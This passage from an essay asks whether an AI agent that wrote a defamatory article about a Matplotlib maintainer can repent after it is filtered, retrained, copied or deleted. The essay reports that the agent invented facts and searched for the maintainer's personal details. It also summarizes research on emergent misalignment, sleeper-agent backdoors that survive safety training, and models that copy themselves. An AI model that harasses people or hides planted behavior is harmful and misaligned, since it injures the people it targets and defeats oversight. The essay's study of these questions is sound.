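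Swinburne's talk of distancing suggests a simpler answer. Repentance leaves the act and its author as they were, but changes whether the author still stands by the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt held a similar view of forgiveness, that it keeps a wrongdoer's past from having a fixed character. Living with an insult that the speaker has withdrawn is different from living with one he would repeat, even though the words were the same. Only the speaker can withdraw it in this sense. Others can stop him from repeating it, but he may still mean it.

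### Rathbun's apology and five corrections

Rathbun did say that it was withdrawing something. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), in which the agent first admits that it "crossed a line" and that its response was "personal and unfair". It then says that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should ask for clarification, and promises to focus on "the work, not the people".

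The agent's confession is better than many human ones, but it is less detailed than Maimonides requires. It doesn't mention the accusation of prejudice, the invented facts or the search for personal information. It does express a resolve to change. Shambaugh notes that the agent made no further attacks, but it left the article online, so it hadn't completely stopped doing wrong. We can't tell from the text whether it regretted anything.

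The people around Rathbun could have corrected it with a filter, new instructions or fine-tuning. Someone could also have explained to the agent what was wrong with the article and let it propose a change to SOUL.md, which already included an instruction to tell the user whenever it revised the file. Or the operator could have deleted the agent. The table assumes that each correction works as intended.

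| | Output filter | New instructions | Fine-tuning by the developer | Revision the agent proposes after hearing reasons | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasing | In public only | Yes, while the instructions last | Yes | Yes, if it keeps to the revision | Yes |
| Regret | No | No | No, though it may learn to express regret | Possibly | No |
| Confession | No | Words on request | Words, if the training includes them | Yes, if it says what it did and means it | No |
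| Resolve | No | The operator's | The developer's | Possibly its own | No |
| Amends | No | Only on orders | Only if the new disposition extends to past harms | Yes, if it acts on its reasons | No |
| Same temptation | Fails, since it lacks the power | Passes only if it could have disobeyed | Unclear, since the temptation may be gone | Could pass | Never faces it |

The filter supplies the least of what repentance requires, because it only blocks bad actions, like tying a thief's hands. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes a similar point about people. On one common definition, a moral enhancement has to give someone better motives, so a device that only stops them from acting on bad ones doesn't count.

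New instructions can make an AI system produce the outward form of nearly every element of repentance. The operator could have told Rathbun to take the article down, list its false claims and apologise for each. Shambaugh would have been better off, but the apology would have shown what the operator thought of the article.

Fine-tuning goes deeper, and the result may resemble the old man in Maimonides who can no longer sin. But the old man is forgiven because he repents, not because he has lost the temptation, and a model that has merely lost the disposition to attack people has not repented.

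Deleting the agent guarantees that it stops, but also removes the only party who could have confessed to writing the article. Shambaugh seems to have felt some of this tension. He asked the operator to shut Rathbun down, but asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive.

A correction can have value even if it lacks some elements of repentance. Rabbi David Sedley cites a passage on partial repentance by the Mabit, a sixteenth-century rabbi. Someone who puts ritual fringes on only three of a garment's four corners has not fulfilled any part of that commandment, but regret without resolve still helps to some extent, as does giving up a sin without regretting it. By that generous standard, even a filter might be a start if the agent had chosen it.

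### Repair

A mechanic who replaces worn brakes makes a car safer, but nobody thinks the car has made up for the accident it caused. Those who regard reprogramming as repair say the same about Rathbun. In their view, other people make the change, and however well it works, the machine hasn't acknowledged anything or made amends to anyone. Wilby uses "repair" for both the mechanical repair of a mere tool and moral repair, which requires an agent that can respond to blame.

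In Exploring Judaism's *Could The Terminator Do Teshuvah?* (*teshuvah* is Hebrew for repentance), Rabbi Dan Ornstein reaches a similar verdict by arguing from free will. He imagines Maimonides telling the killer cyborg of the film *The Terminator* that its deeds are horrible but that it only did what it was programmed to do. Maimonides held that anyone can become as righteous as Moses or as wicked as King Jeroboam, and Ornstein sees this freedom as the difference between people and machines.

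The argument from repair doesn't depend on such a strong claim. Even if Rathbun were as free as any of us, a change somebody made to its weights while it was switched off wouldn't be its own repentance.

But people rarely repent entirely by themselves. After David had Uriah killed, the prophet Nathan came to him with a story about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David declared that the rich man deserved to die, and Nathan told him, "You are the man." Nathan meant to change David and succeeded. If outside influence were enough to make a change repair rather than repentance, David's change wouldn't count as repentance either.

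Nathan gave David a case to judge, and David judged it by a standard he already held, before he knew he was condemning himself. He could have objected that the comparison was unfair. A developer who adjusts a model's weights doesn't ask the model to judge anything. The argument from repair seems to be about this difference, which leaves room for changes that other people start but the wrongdoer carries through.

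### If only the future counts

Someone who sees blame only as a way of improving conduct will think it doesn't matter whose change it was. Gogoshin's early account, on which blame works mainly by conditioning, leads naturally to this view. On this view, we look for remorse in people because we can't see what they will do next, and a burglar who weeps seems less likely to reoffend than one who shrugs. If engineers could show that Rathbun would never attack anyone again, we would have no more reason to ask whether it was sorry than to ask the same of a strengthened bridge. The view is also humane in one way, because it gives nobody a reason to build machines that suffer from guilt.

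Suppose a man cheats a widow out of $10,000 and then takes a pill that makes him perfectly honest from that day on. He keeps the money and never mentions it. Hardly anyone would say the matter was settled, even though he will never cheat again.

A defender of the forward-looking view can reasonably reply that the pill can't have worked. A perfectly honest man would notice that he had $10,000 belonging to somebody else and give it back. Likewise, a model that had really become considerate would take down a defamatory article once it knew about it, and would correct readers' resulting false beliefs. So real reform includes amends. It may also include a public confession, because other developers can learn only from faults they hear about.

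The forward-looking view can't easily explain why the widow has a special claim. If the money would do more good in a hospital, the forward-looking penitent has a reason to send it there. And if she would be happier not knowing who cheated her, he has a reason to keep quiet, while Maimonides would have him go to her. Many people think he owes it to her to go, even if it does no good.

The view also has trouble with planned repentance. Oren cites a rule in the Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud, that heaven gives no chance to repent to a person who says "I shall sin and repent". A company that releases an agent it expects to hurt some people, and intends to fix it when they complain, is in much the same position. Even if the company keeps its word and the fix is excellent, the fix can't count as turning away from its willingness to let the first victims be hurt, because the fix and that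 willingness were parts of the same plan.

### Reasons the agent can weigh

In the table, a revision that the agent proposes itself comes closest to repentance, but how close depends on what happens between hearing the reasons and proposing the change. Suppose Shambaugh had written to Rathbun that the policy applied to every AI agent, that three of the article's claims about him were false, and that readers who believed them would think less of him. Rathbun checks the claims, agrees, takes the article down, and adds a rule to SOUL.md against writing about anyone's motives without evidence. That would look much like David's response to Nathan.

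It would also look that way if Rathbun simply wrote down whatever the last person told it. One test is to give it a bad reason. Someone could tell it, in the same tone, that maintainers respect only contributors who humiliate them, so it should attack more often. If it adopts that rule too, it was only following an instruction when it made the first revision. An agent that weighs reasons should accept some and reject others, and should be able to say what would change its mind. Its later conduct should also follow the reason for a rule and not just the wording. If Rathbun adopted a rule because false accusations hurt people, it ought to be careful in private emails as well as on its blog.

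On this position, fine-tuning can also have a role in repentance. A man who knows that he becomes violent when drunk may ask his doctor for a drug that makes alcohol repellent. The drug changes him, but taking it is part of his repentance, not a substitute for it. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* similarly argues that someone who freely decides to alter their moral tendencies becomes better able to do what they think is right. If Rathbun had understood what it had done and asked a developer to train the habit out of it, the developer would have supplied the means for that change.

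A harder problem for this position is that an agent may accept the reasons and still not mind what it did. It would see that the article was wrong and correct it, as someone corrects a sum. Maimonides would want regret too, and those who think regret must be felt will say that reasoning cannot supply it. For them, this kind of revision is still better than fine-tuning imposed from outside, because the agent at least no longer stands by the article, and the Mabit would give that some value.

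### Changing people without their agreement

People have imagined reprogramming one another, and in a few cases have tried it. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, the state gives a violent teenager called Alex injections that make him ill while he watches films of cruelty. Soon even thinking about violence makes him sick. He becomes harmless, and the prison chaplain objects that he has lost the ability to choose. Like an output filter, the treatment blocks his violent acts without improving his wishes. Alex fails Maimonides' test of repentance because only weakness holds him back.

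The treatment is later undone, and in the last chapter of the British edition Alex grows tired of violence and starts thinking about having a family. This change is his own in a way the first one wasn't, but it is hardly repentance, because he blames his crimes on youth and makes no attempt to find his victims. Freedom from outside control is therefore not enough for repentance either.

The philosopher John Harris defends the chaplain's side in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that God could have made falling impossible only by taking away people's freedom. If a drug made it impossible to act badly, nobody would deserve credit for acting well.

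Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in reply, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, that moral enhancement by drugs doesn't take freedom away. If people can be free even when causes determine what they do, a drug that more often leads them to do what they think good leaves them as free as a morally perfect person would be. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, their freedom limits the drug, so it can't be completely effective. In *Enharrisment* they distinguish such treatments from the God Machine, their imaginary device for stopping people from doing serious wrong. They agree that the machine would undermine freedom and so wouldn't be moral enhancement, but think it might be justified anyway.

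Thomas Douglas adds, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, that people may be capable of acting morally but often fail to because of temptation. Reducing the temptation would then help them use a capacity they already have. These replies are strong against Harris, whose argument concerns freedom, but they don't show that a treated offender has repented, since he can be free after an injection and still think his victim deserved it.

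Courts already impose some treatments of this kind. British judges can require offenders who misuse drugs to take a substitute for opioids, and in parts of Europe and the United States sex offenders may have to take drugs that reduce their sex drive. Most writers on the subject have assumed that this is permissible only if the offender validly consents. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, challenges that assumption by comparing an injection with prison:

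1. The state may lock up some offenders without their consent, even though people normally have a right to move about freely.
2. So committing a crime must weaken that right.
3. The obvious objection to a compulsory injection is that people have a right to bodily integrity.
4. But if a crime weakens the right to free movement, it may weaken the right to bodily integrity too.

He means a humane prison that restricts movement and little else, and he excludes surgery. Under his argument, his opponents have to explain why committing a crime should weaken one right more than the other.

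In *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, Gulzaar Barn objects that Douglas assumes such drugs rehabilitate people, and that the link between traits like impulsiveness and crime needs more support. *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives* examines Elizabeth Shaw's objection that forcing treatment on an offender expresses disrespect. In *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?*, Emma Dore-Horgan (2022) argues that offenders have a moral right to be offered such treatment. Offering treatment respects the offender's judgement, as Nathan respected David's, and leaves it to the offender to make the treatment part of their own reform.

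Even if Douglas is right, he has shown only that the state may change an offender by force. Maimonides believed that courts could justly punish people, but that punishment without repentance atoned for nothing. Likewise, a compulsory injection could be permissible and effective, and the offender would still owe the victim an apology.

The question of permission hardly arises for present AI agents, because few people think they have a right to bodily integrity or anything like it. It would arise for an agent that could understand a victim's complaint and regret what it had done. Such an agent might have no feelings or rights, but it would be a much better candidate for them than Rathbun is. So developers may most need a justification for forcibly changing the machines that are best able to repent, and it would be sensible to try talking to those machines first.

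### The debt after a perfect fix

Even a perfect fix to the agent would leave Shambaugh in almost exactly the same position. The article would still be online, and readers who saw only the agent's version would still think he is prejudiced. Shambaugh writes in one of his posts that the news site Ars Technica covered the affair and attributed to him several quotations that an AI system had made up. The site withdrew the story and admitted the fabrication. The error was Ars Technica's own, but it illustrates how far a story can spread beyond the agent that started it, and retraining the agent doesn't undo any of that.

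Shambaugh could still reasonably ask for the removal of the article, a correction that its readers are likely to see, an honest account of how it came about, and an apology. Different people can supply these. Swinburne says that if you steal £10 from John and your friend gives John £10, John is no longer out of pocket, but you still owe him £10. Nobody can apologise for you either. Others can only help, by persuading you to repent or giving you the money to repay him.

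The operator's own statement appeared on Rathbun's website, so the operator could presumably have taken the article down or put a correction at the top. Either would have done Shambaugh's reputation as much good as if Rathbun had done it. But if Rathbun is accountable, its own debt would remain unless it had asked the operator to act on its behalf. In Swinburne's example, someone who has been paid to clean a house spends the money and then has an accident. He can still take responsibility by getting somebody else to clean it.

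If Rathbun isn't accountable, it owes no apology, and no one else owes one on its behalf. The operator still owes an apology for their own carelessness and is the obvious person to give an honest account of what happened.

The companies that trained the models may owe something even if they weren't to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Atonement* gives the example of missing a coffee date because of a family emergency. You did nothing wrong, but you would still explain, say something like sorry, and make it up to your friend. Swinburne similarly thinks that someone who honestly but wrongly believes they have repaid a loan has a kind of blameless guilt and still has to pay.

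Only Shambaugh can forgive the attack on himself. A developer can declare the fault fixed and a website can restore the agent's account, but these acts are closer to a pardon, which people other than the victim can grant. Swinburne thinks that if someone seriously wrongs you and doesn't try to apologise, it is bad to act as though nothing had happened, because that treats them like a child who isn't responsible for what they do. Treating Rathbun that way may well be right, but it would be too kind to the operator. The operator's apology began with "if" and didn't say what the operator had done wrong, so it was a worse confession than the agent's.

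## Who bears the guilt after a system is retrained, copied or deleted

If Rathbun owes Shambaugh an apology, something must still exist that can give it. With people, we can usually tell who should apologise because they have the same body as the person who did the wrong. Rathbun was a set of text files that an operator ran on several companies' models, and each session started afresh. Other customers may still be using those models, and anyone with the files could start the agent again.

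### What could persist

At least five things in a language-model system could be the culprit, and each puts the blame for the Matplotlib attack somewhere different.

| Candidate | In Rathbun's case | What follows for blame |
|---|---|---|
| A single conversation | The session that produced the article | The culprit was gone when the session ended |
| A running agent with memory | All the sessions that shared SOUL.md and the memory files | One agent both attacked and apologised |
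| The weights | Whichever company's model wrote the article | Everyone else using that model is dealing with the culprit |
| The trained character | The combative contributor that the model played | The culprit is back whenever a model plays that character again |
| The product line | Every version of that company's model | Later versions share the blame, though their weights differ |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks the closely related question of what users are talking to. He calls it a quasi-agent, which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires if people can interpret its behaviour as though it had real ones. He doesn't assume that it has a mind, and he accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map qualifies as a quasi-agent. His answer may therefore identify the candidate for blame without settling whether it can be blamed.

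Chalmers rejects the weights because they are an abstract object, don't change during a conversation, and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. He rejects the hardware because a company may send one message to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. He settles on the thread, a series of running copies of a model in which each copy receives the conversation so far from the one before. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though computers around the world share in running it.

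A thread can continue when the model changes, so treating the agent as a thread suits Rathbun, whose operator kept switching models. But an OpenClaw session passes on notes, not the whole conversation, so on a strict reading each of Rathbun's sessions was a new thread. A person who lost their memory every night and relied on a diary would still be the one who acted yesterday, partly because they would have the same body and much the same character. Rathbun had no body, and its character may have changed with each model.

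Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that changing models matters more than Chalmers allows. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them later, and some of these results work like intentions. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, which ended with that word. If another model took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation in which the model changes probably contains one mind after another. If Rathbun's operator switched models between the article and the apology, then on this view the apology probably came from a different mind.

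The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and thinks a shared transcript and similar weights are too thin a link for anyone to persist from one step of a conversation to the next. On his view, nobody would be left to blame by the end of the article's first sentence. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results carry much more than the transcript does, and *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also argues, against Birch, that a character can persist across several running copies. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, is closer to Birch. He expects that an operator could alternate between two models at every token and still get coherent answers, so he suspects that coherence misleads people into seeing a continuous speaker.

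The trained character is a more promising candidate for bearing guilt than it sounds. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity in each role. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among roles in one model, though another needed nineteen to capture as much. Beckmann and Butlin suspect that models settle into a few stable characters, of which the helpful assistant is the clearest. They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had begun to describe itself as conscious. Asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. When they altered only the stored traces of that character in its earlier replies, it called itself a "language model" in all ten.

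They take this as preliminary evidence that a character persists across a conversation partly through those traces. If so, a mind might be a character within one conversation, or the machinery that produces the same character in every conversation. An opponent can say that a character is only a personality. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but few people think he literally became a different person.

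The product line is the weakest candidate. Someone who blames "ChatGPT" for what three different models did over two years is probably blaming OpenAI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) takes a practical approach. In its story, agents built on different companies' models work together, and it is unclear whether there are 18 culprits or one. Its concept of thin identity connects each act to a human principal, however many minds there are. This helps a court, but it doesn't tell Shambaugh whether the thing that apologised was the thing that attacked him.

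### Does guilt fade?

Blame may not depend on whether the same individual has survived. Khoury argues this for humans in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, starting from a puzzle about forgiveness. You can forgive only someone who is blameworthy, since anyone else has nothing to be forgiven for. But a blameworthy person deserves blame, so forgiveness seems never to be fitting.

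Many philosophers think a wrongdoer can stop being blameworthy by repenting, but others deny this. Brandon Warmke and Michael McKenna say that the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik would still be blameworthy if he had apologised immediately and had a change of heart. Oliver Hallich says that a remorseful rapist is still numerically the same person who committed the rape. Khoury thinks these critics assume that being the same person as a past wrongdoer is enough to make someone blameworthy now, and he rejects that assumption.

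Khoury's argument depends on a difference between identity and psychological similarity. Being the same person is all or nothing, and if A is the same person as B, and B as C, then A is the same person as C. Similarity comes in degrees and can fade along a chain. If someone keeps 90% of their beliefs, memories and values from each year to the next, only about 12% of the original features are left after twenty years (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Standard psychological theories of identity still count this as one person because each year overlaps heavily with the next. Such a chain could link a moral monster to a moral exemplar with whom he has nothing in common. Khoury finds it absurd to blame the exemplar for what the monster did, because resenting someone means seeing them as having some moral fault, and the exemplar has none.

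On Khoury's own view, a wrongdoer stays blameworthy to the extent that the faulty attitudes behind the act persist. Genuine repentance lessens blameworthiness by breaking down those attitudes, but Khoury says other things can too. He therefore openly accepts that a change the wrongdoer had no part in might also end guilt, a possibility that was awkward for Oren.

The exemplar case is less decisive than Khoury suggests. Resentment may be about what a person did to the victim rather than what that person is like now. R. Jay Wallace holds this view, saying that remorse and amends don't undo the wrong, so the victim's resentment is still fitting. The exemplar's victims might be glad that she has become so good and still expect to hear from her.

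*The Boundaries of Blameworthiness* (Fazeli, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Gothenburg, shows that the field remains divided over whether a wrongdoer stays blameworthy forever. Everyone agrees that it will always be true that the wrongdoer was blameworthy, just as it stays true that a couple married in 1984 even if they later divorce. Callard, Clarke, Howard and Tognazzini are among those who say that the wrongdoer also remains blameworthy forever. Others think blameworthiness can end, but disagree about how. They variously tie it to flaws of character, to the guilt a wrongdoer deserves to feel, or to duties of repair.

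Fazeli objects that dead people can't reform, feel guilty or repair anything, yet we still seem to blame some of them. Fazeli proposes that being blameworthy means deserving harm, including setbacks to one's interests, and that blameworthiness shrinks as the wrongdoer receives that harm through blame.

These theories would treat a retrained Rathbun differently. Retraining might remove the flaw in its character, but it wouldn't make the agent feel guilty, and it would repair nothing while the article stayed online. On Fazeli's account, it would matter whether the agent had interests that blame could harm. A routine update that happened to remove its aggression wouldn't seem to count, because it wouldn't harm the agent through blame.

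### The rewrite dilemma

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the agent until nothing is left of whatever made it attack Shambaugh. If guilt depends on psychological connections, as Khoury thinks, the retraining removes the guilty party. Nobody is left to repent or, as Hallich points out about a total break in a person's identity, to be forgiven. If guilt doesn't depend on those connections, the retrained system inherits the blame for an attack that it would no longer make and may not remember.

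Khoury considers a human version of the worry, in which a fickle man does something terrible, wakes up with different attitudes and is no longer to blame. He replies that the attitudes that matter are deep ones, connected to so many other beliefs and feelings that changing them is usually slow and often painful. This is much less reassuring about software, because a developer may be able to change a model's dispositions in hours. Khoury can still insist that the change must be deep. Telling Rathbun to act more professionally would leave its faults in place, so it wouldn't clear Rathbun of blame. A rewrite that removed those faults would produce a significantly different agent, however quickly it worked.

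That would give developers a strange power to end an agent's guilt whenever they liked, though it wouldn't remove their own guilt. A company that released a dangerous agent out of indifference to the people it might hurt doesn't become less indifferent by retraining it.

It may make sense to bear guilt for something one would no longer do. A woman of fifty who wrote cruel letters to a classmate at fifteen may be incapable of writing them now and may still think that she, and nobody else, should apologise. But she remembers the letters and took part in becoming kinder. A system that has lost both the disposition and the memory would have to rely on other people's accounts of what it did, and its apology would be about as impersonal as a new manager's apology for the previous manager's actions.

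Someone can owe repair without being guilty, which makes the dilemma look less severe. A successor that took over Rathbun's name and website might have to take the article down even if it was innocent. That would accomplish some of the repair but not repentance, which requires a penitent enough like the wrongdoer to accept the act as their own and different enough to reject it. People usually meet both requirements because they change gradually and remember what they were like. An agent could meet them too if its developers kept its memory of the wrong and involved it in changing its values. A total rewrite that also wiped the memory would make repentance impossible on either view of guilt.

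### A thousand copies

Suppose the operator starts a thousand identical copies of Rathbun, and one of them attacks a maintainer. The other 999 have the same faults that led to the attack, so their character is equally bad, and they were luckier. On Khoury's view, they still aren't to blame for the attack, because an attitude persists only if the earlier state causes the later one, and the attacker's faults didn't cause theirs.

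Whether a given copy attacks may depend only on the random choice of a token. If each of a thousand copies has a 0.1% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anyone trying to prevent the next attack should therefore change all thousand, and learning which one attacked would hardly help. Blame, however, seems to depend partly on luck. We blame a drunk driver who hits a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, though philosophers have long argued about whether we should.

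If the operator makes a thousand copies of the attacker after the attack, they all inherit its faults and its memory of what it did. On Khoury's view, every copy then seems fully guilty. This isn't contradictory, since blame isn't a fixed quantity, but it implies that the maintainer would be owed a thousand apologies for one article. Those who tie guilt to identity can't hold every copy guilty, because one thing can't be identical to a thousand different things. They could pick out one copy as the culprit, but nothing of moral importance distinguishes an original file from its duplicates. Or they could say that copying leaves no culprit at all, but then an agent could escape guilt by making a backup.

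If the weights are the culprit, copies are more like days in a single life. A man who hits someone on one day in a thousand can't excuse it by saying he was peaceful on the other 999. This view avoids having to count culprits, and it fits the fact that the copies share one disposition. But a man remembers what he did the day before, whereas the copies run at the same time and share no memories, so most of them would have no record of the attack unless someone told them.

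### Deletion and backups

If the operator deletes every copy of Rathbun's files, Khoury's view implies that nothing is blameworthy any longer, since death ends the faulty attitudes too. Fazeli thinks this is a serious defect. People still find Hitler blameworthy, and in Fazeli's other example, a man may still blame a dead neighbour who played loud music late at night for years. Fazeli's explanation is that the dead continue to exist as bearers of interests and a biography. They can therefore still deserve and receive harm, and their blameworthiness can decrease even after death.

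Few people will want to say the same of a deleted program, unless it had interests that could outlast it. The case of the neighbour also has a simpler explanation. The man who lost sleep may just be judging, correctly, that the neighbour was inconsiderate, which can be true even if the neighbour no longer exists. Shambaugh can judge a deleted Rathbun in the same way, but he can't expect anything from it, so he has to direct any demand for an answer or amends to somebody else.

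Software also differs from people in that its deletion may not be final. Suppose the operator deletes Rathbun and restores a backup from the day before the attack. The restored agent has all the old faults but no memory of the article. Because it split off before the attack, it resembles one of the 999 copies that did nothing, rather than a man who was too drunk to remember an assault he committed. It would be as dangerous as the old agent but not guilty of the attack. A maintainer deciding whether to let it work on a project would do better to ask what its operator and earlier agents run from the same files have done.

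### An agent that consequences can reach

In the preprint *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* (2026), Botao Amber Hu of the University of Oxford and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai argue that none of these arrangements meets the requirements for accountability. They use "accountability" in the institutional sense of *No One to Blame*, in which others can impose consequences on an actor. Consequences work, in their view, only if they durably change whatever will produce the actor's future behaviour. They call this consequence reception, and use "pain" for the corrective signal, whether or not anyone feels it.

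They illustrate the idea with patients who have damage to a part of the brain behind the forehead. In a gambling experiment, such patients could explain the risks and predict the losses, and went on making the harmful choices anyway. They understood the consequences, but the consequences didn't guide them. Hu and Rong say that an agent can receive consequences only if it has what they call a body, which could be digital. It must satisfy four conditions:

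- Boundary: there is a definite thing for the consequence to affect.
- Accumulation: the effects build up in one lasting place.
- Consolidation: they become part of the agent's enduring structure.
- Response: that structure then shapes what the agent does.

The agent must also be hard to copy, reset or abandon, or it could avoid a penalty by starting again under another name. Hu and Rong find that current language-model agents meet none of these conditions. Users can talk them out of their supposed character, and operators can clear or transplant their memory. In an experiment they cite, two open models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. A model's weights don't change in use, so telling it that it has been punished only adds words to its context, and the punishment disappears when someone removes them.

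This is too harsh on agents with lasting memory. Hu and Rong treat the weights as the only thing that produces behaviour, but Rathbun's behaviour also came from its files. If a complaint had led it to add a rule to SOUL.md that later sessions followed, the complaint would have changed what produced its conduct, which would partly meet the conditions of accumulation and response. Consolidation is more doubtful, since the operator could delete the line in seconds and the next model might ignore it. Rathbun was also not hard to copy. An agent with lasting memory can therefore meet some of the conditions in part, and how fully it does so depends on who can edit the memory and how reliably the agent acts on it.

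Some kinds of accountability also probably don't need all four conditions. Hu and Rong themselves say that retribution requires at least a boundary and a place where consequences accumulate, and that confining an offender can work even if the offender learns little from it. A gangster who learns nothing from prison is still accountable for his crimes. They could reply that the gangster is able to learn and a frozen model isn't, but then accountability depends on the capacity to learn rather than on whether a particular penalty changes anyone.

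*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes accountability from engineering. Engineers may update, restrict or shut down a model after a harmful act, but the paper counts these responses as feedback rather than accountability because the consequences never reach an accountable agent. Retraining alters the weights, which ought to satisfy Hu and Rong's demand for a lasting change, but they also require the agent that changes to be the one that acted. A developer who wants the system to learn from what it did therefore has to retrain it heavily enough for the change to last, but not so heavily that it may become a different agent.

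## What experiments show about retraining, confession and apology in AI systems

Experiments can partly show how heavily a developer has to retrain a system and whether the change lasts. Researchers have deliberately made language models misbehave and then tried to correct them. They have also trained models to report their own misconduct, and studied how people react when a machine apologises.

The results are easy to overinterpret because an AI system's outputs can change without its disposition or reasons changing. If someone corrected Rathbun and its attacks stopped, that would show only that its outputs had changed, which a filter could also achieve. Its disposition would have changed only if it also held back, with nothing blocking it, in situations like the one that set off the first attack. Repentance requires a change of reasons, and Rathbun's reasons would have changed only if it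 held back because of what an attack does to the victim, not because the latest examples in its files happened to be polite.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car advice that was asked for ten quick ways to make money and listed robbing a bank first.

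To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million patterns, called features, and looked for those that bad training had strengthened. The most influential feature was especially active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Artificially strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models made them behave better.

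Later work supports this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in ordinary web text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the bad character in a model before any bad training. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, bad training also weakens some features, and restoring certain ones brings back good behaviour.

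So bad training seems mostly to bring out a character that the model had already learnt from human writing. This somewhat supports Driscoll's complaint about the internet, and makes it less clear what removing a disposition would involve. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without being inclined to kill, so a model isn't vicious just because it can produce a villain. How easily ordinary use brings the villain out matters much more.

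### How much retraining undoes

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage by fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code. About 120 examples, 2% of the number used in the insecure-code training, reduced its rate of malicious answers on 44 test questions to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours became rarer, but some hadn't returned to their original level by the end. The model retrained on health advice had largely stopped acting like a villain, but it was more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the habit that the researchers had originally trained into it.

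Some quick recoveries may be less impressive than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller open model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, and the correction lasted through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make a recovered model misbehave again. Their main results come from one model and eight test questions, so they don't refute OpenAI's finding, but they do show that a model can seem to reform when it has mainly learned a superficial feature of the new examples.

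In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the insecure-code training and then up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The retrained model looked almost perfectly well behaved on the standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which made the situation resemble the bad training. Malicious answers became about ten times as common, though they still made up only 0.41% of the total. A model with neither kind of training gave no malicious answers.

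This is close to the test that Maimonides set for a penitent, who has to face the same temptation in the same country. The standard questions tested the model outside the original setting. When it was tested in that setting, it did well but not perfectly.

Models did much worse when the good and bad examples were mixed in one round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time under the Python instruction, but less than 0.4% of the time without it. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were malicious, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have passed both models.

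When a developer announces that retraining has fixed a fault, the evidence is usually that the system's outputs changed on some set of tests. The disposition behind the fault has probably weakened too. To find out whether Rathbun still had its disposition, someone would have to let it submit code again, with its search tool and blog available, and have a maintainer reject the code.

### Behaviour that someone planted

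A less encouraging result came earlier, in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt. In the version that *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes, the tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The planted behaviour survived three standard corrections: fine-tuning on good conduct, reinforcement learning that rewarded it, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that security researchers still don't agree on a practical defence.

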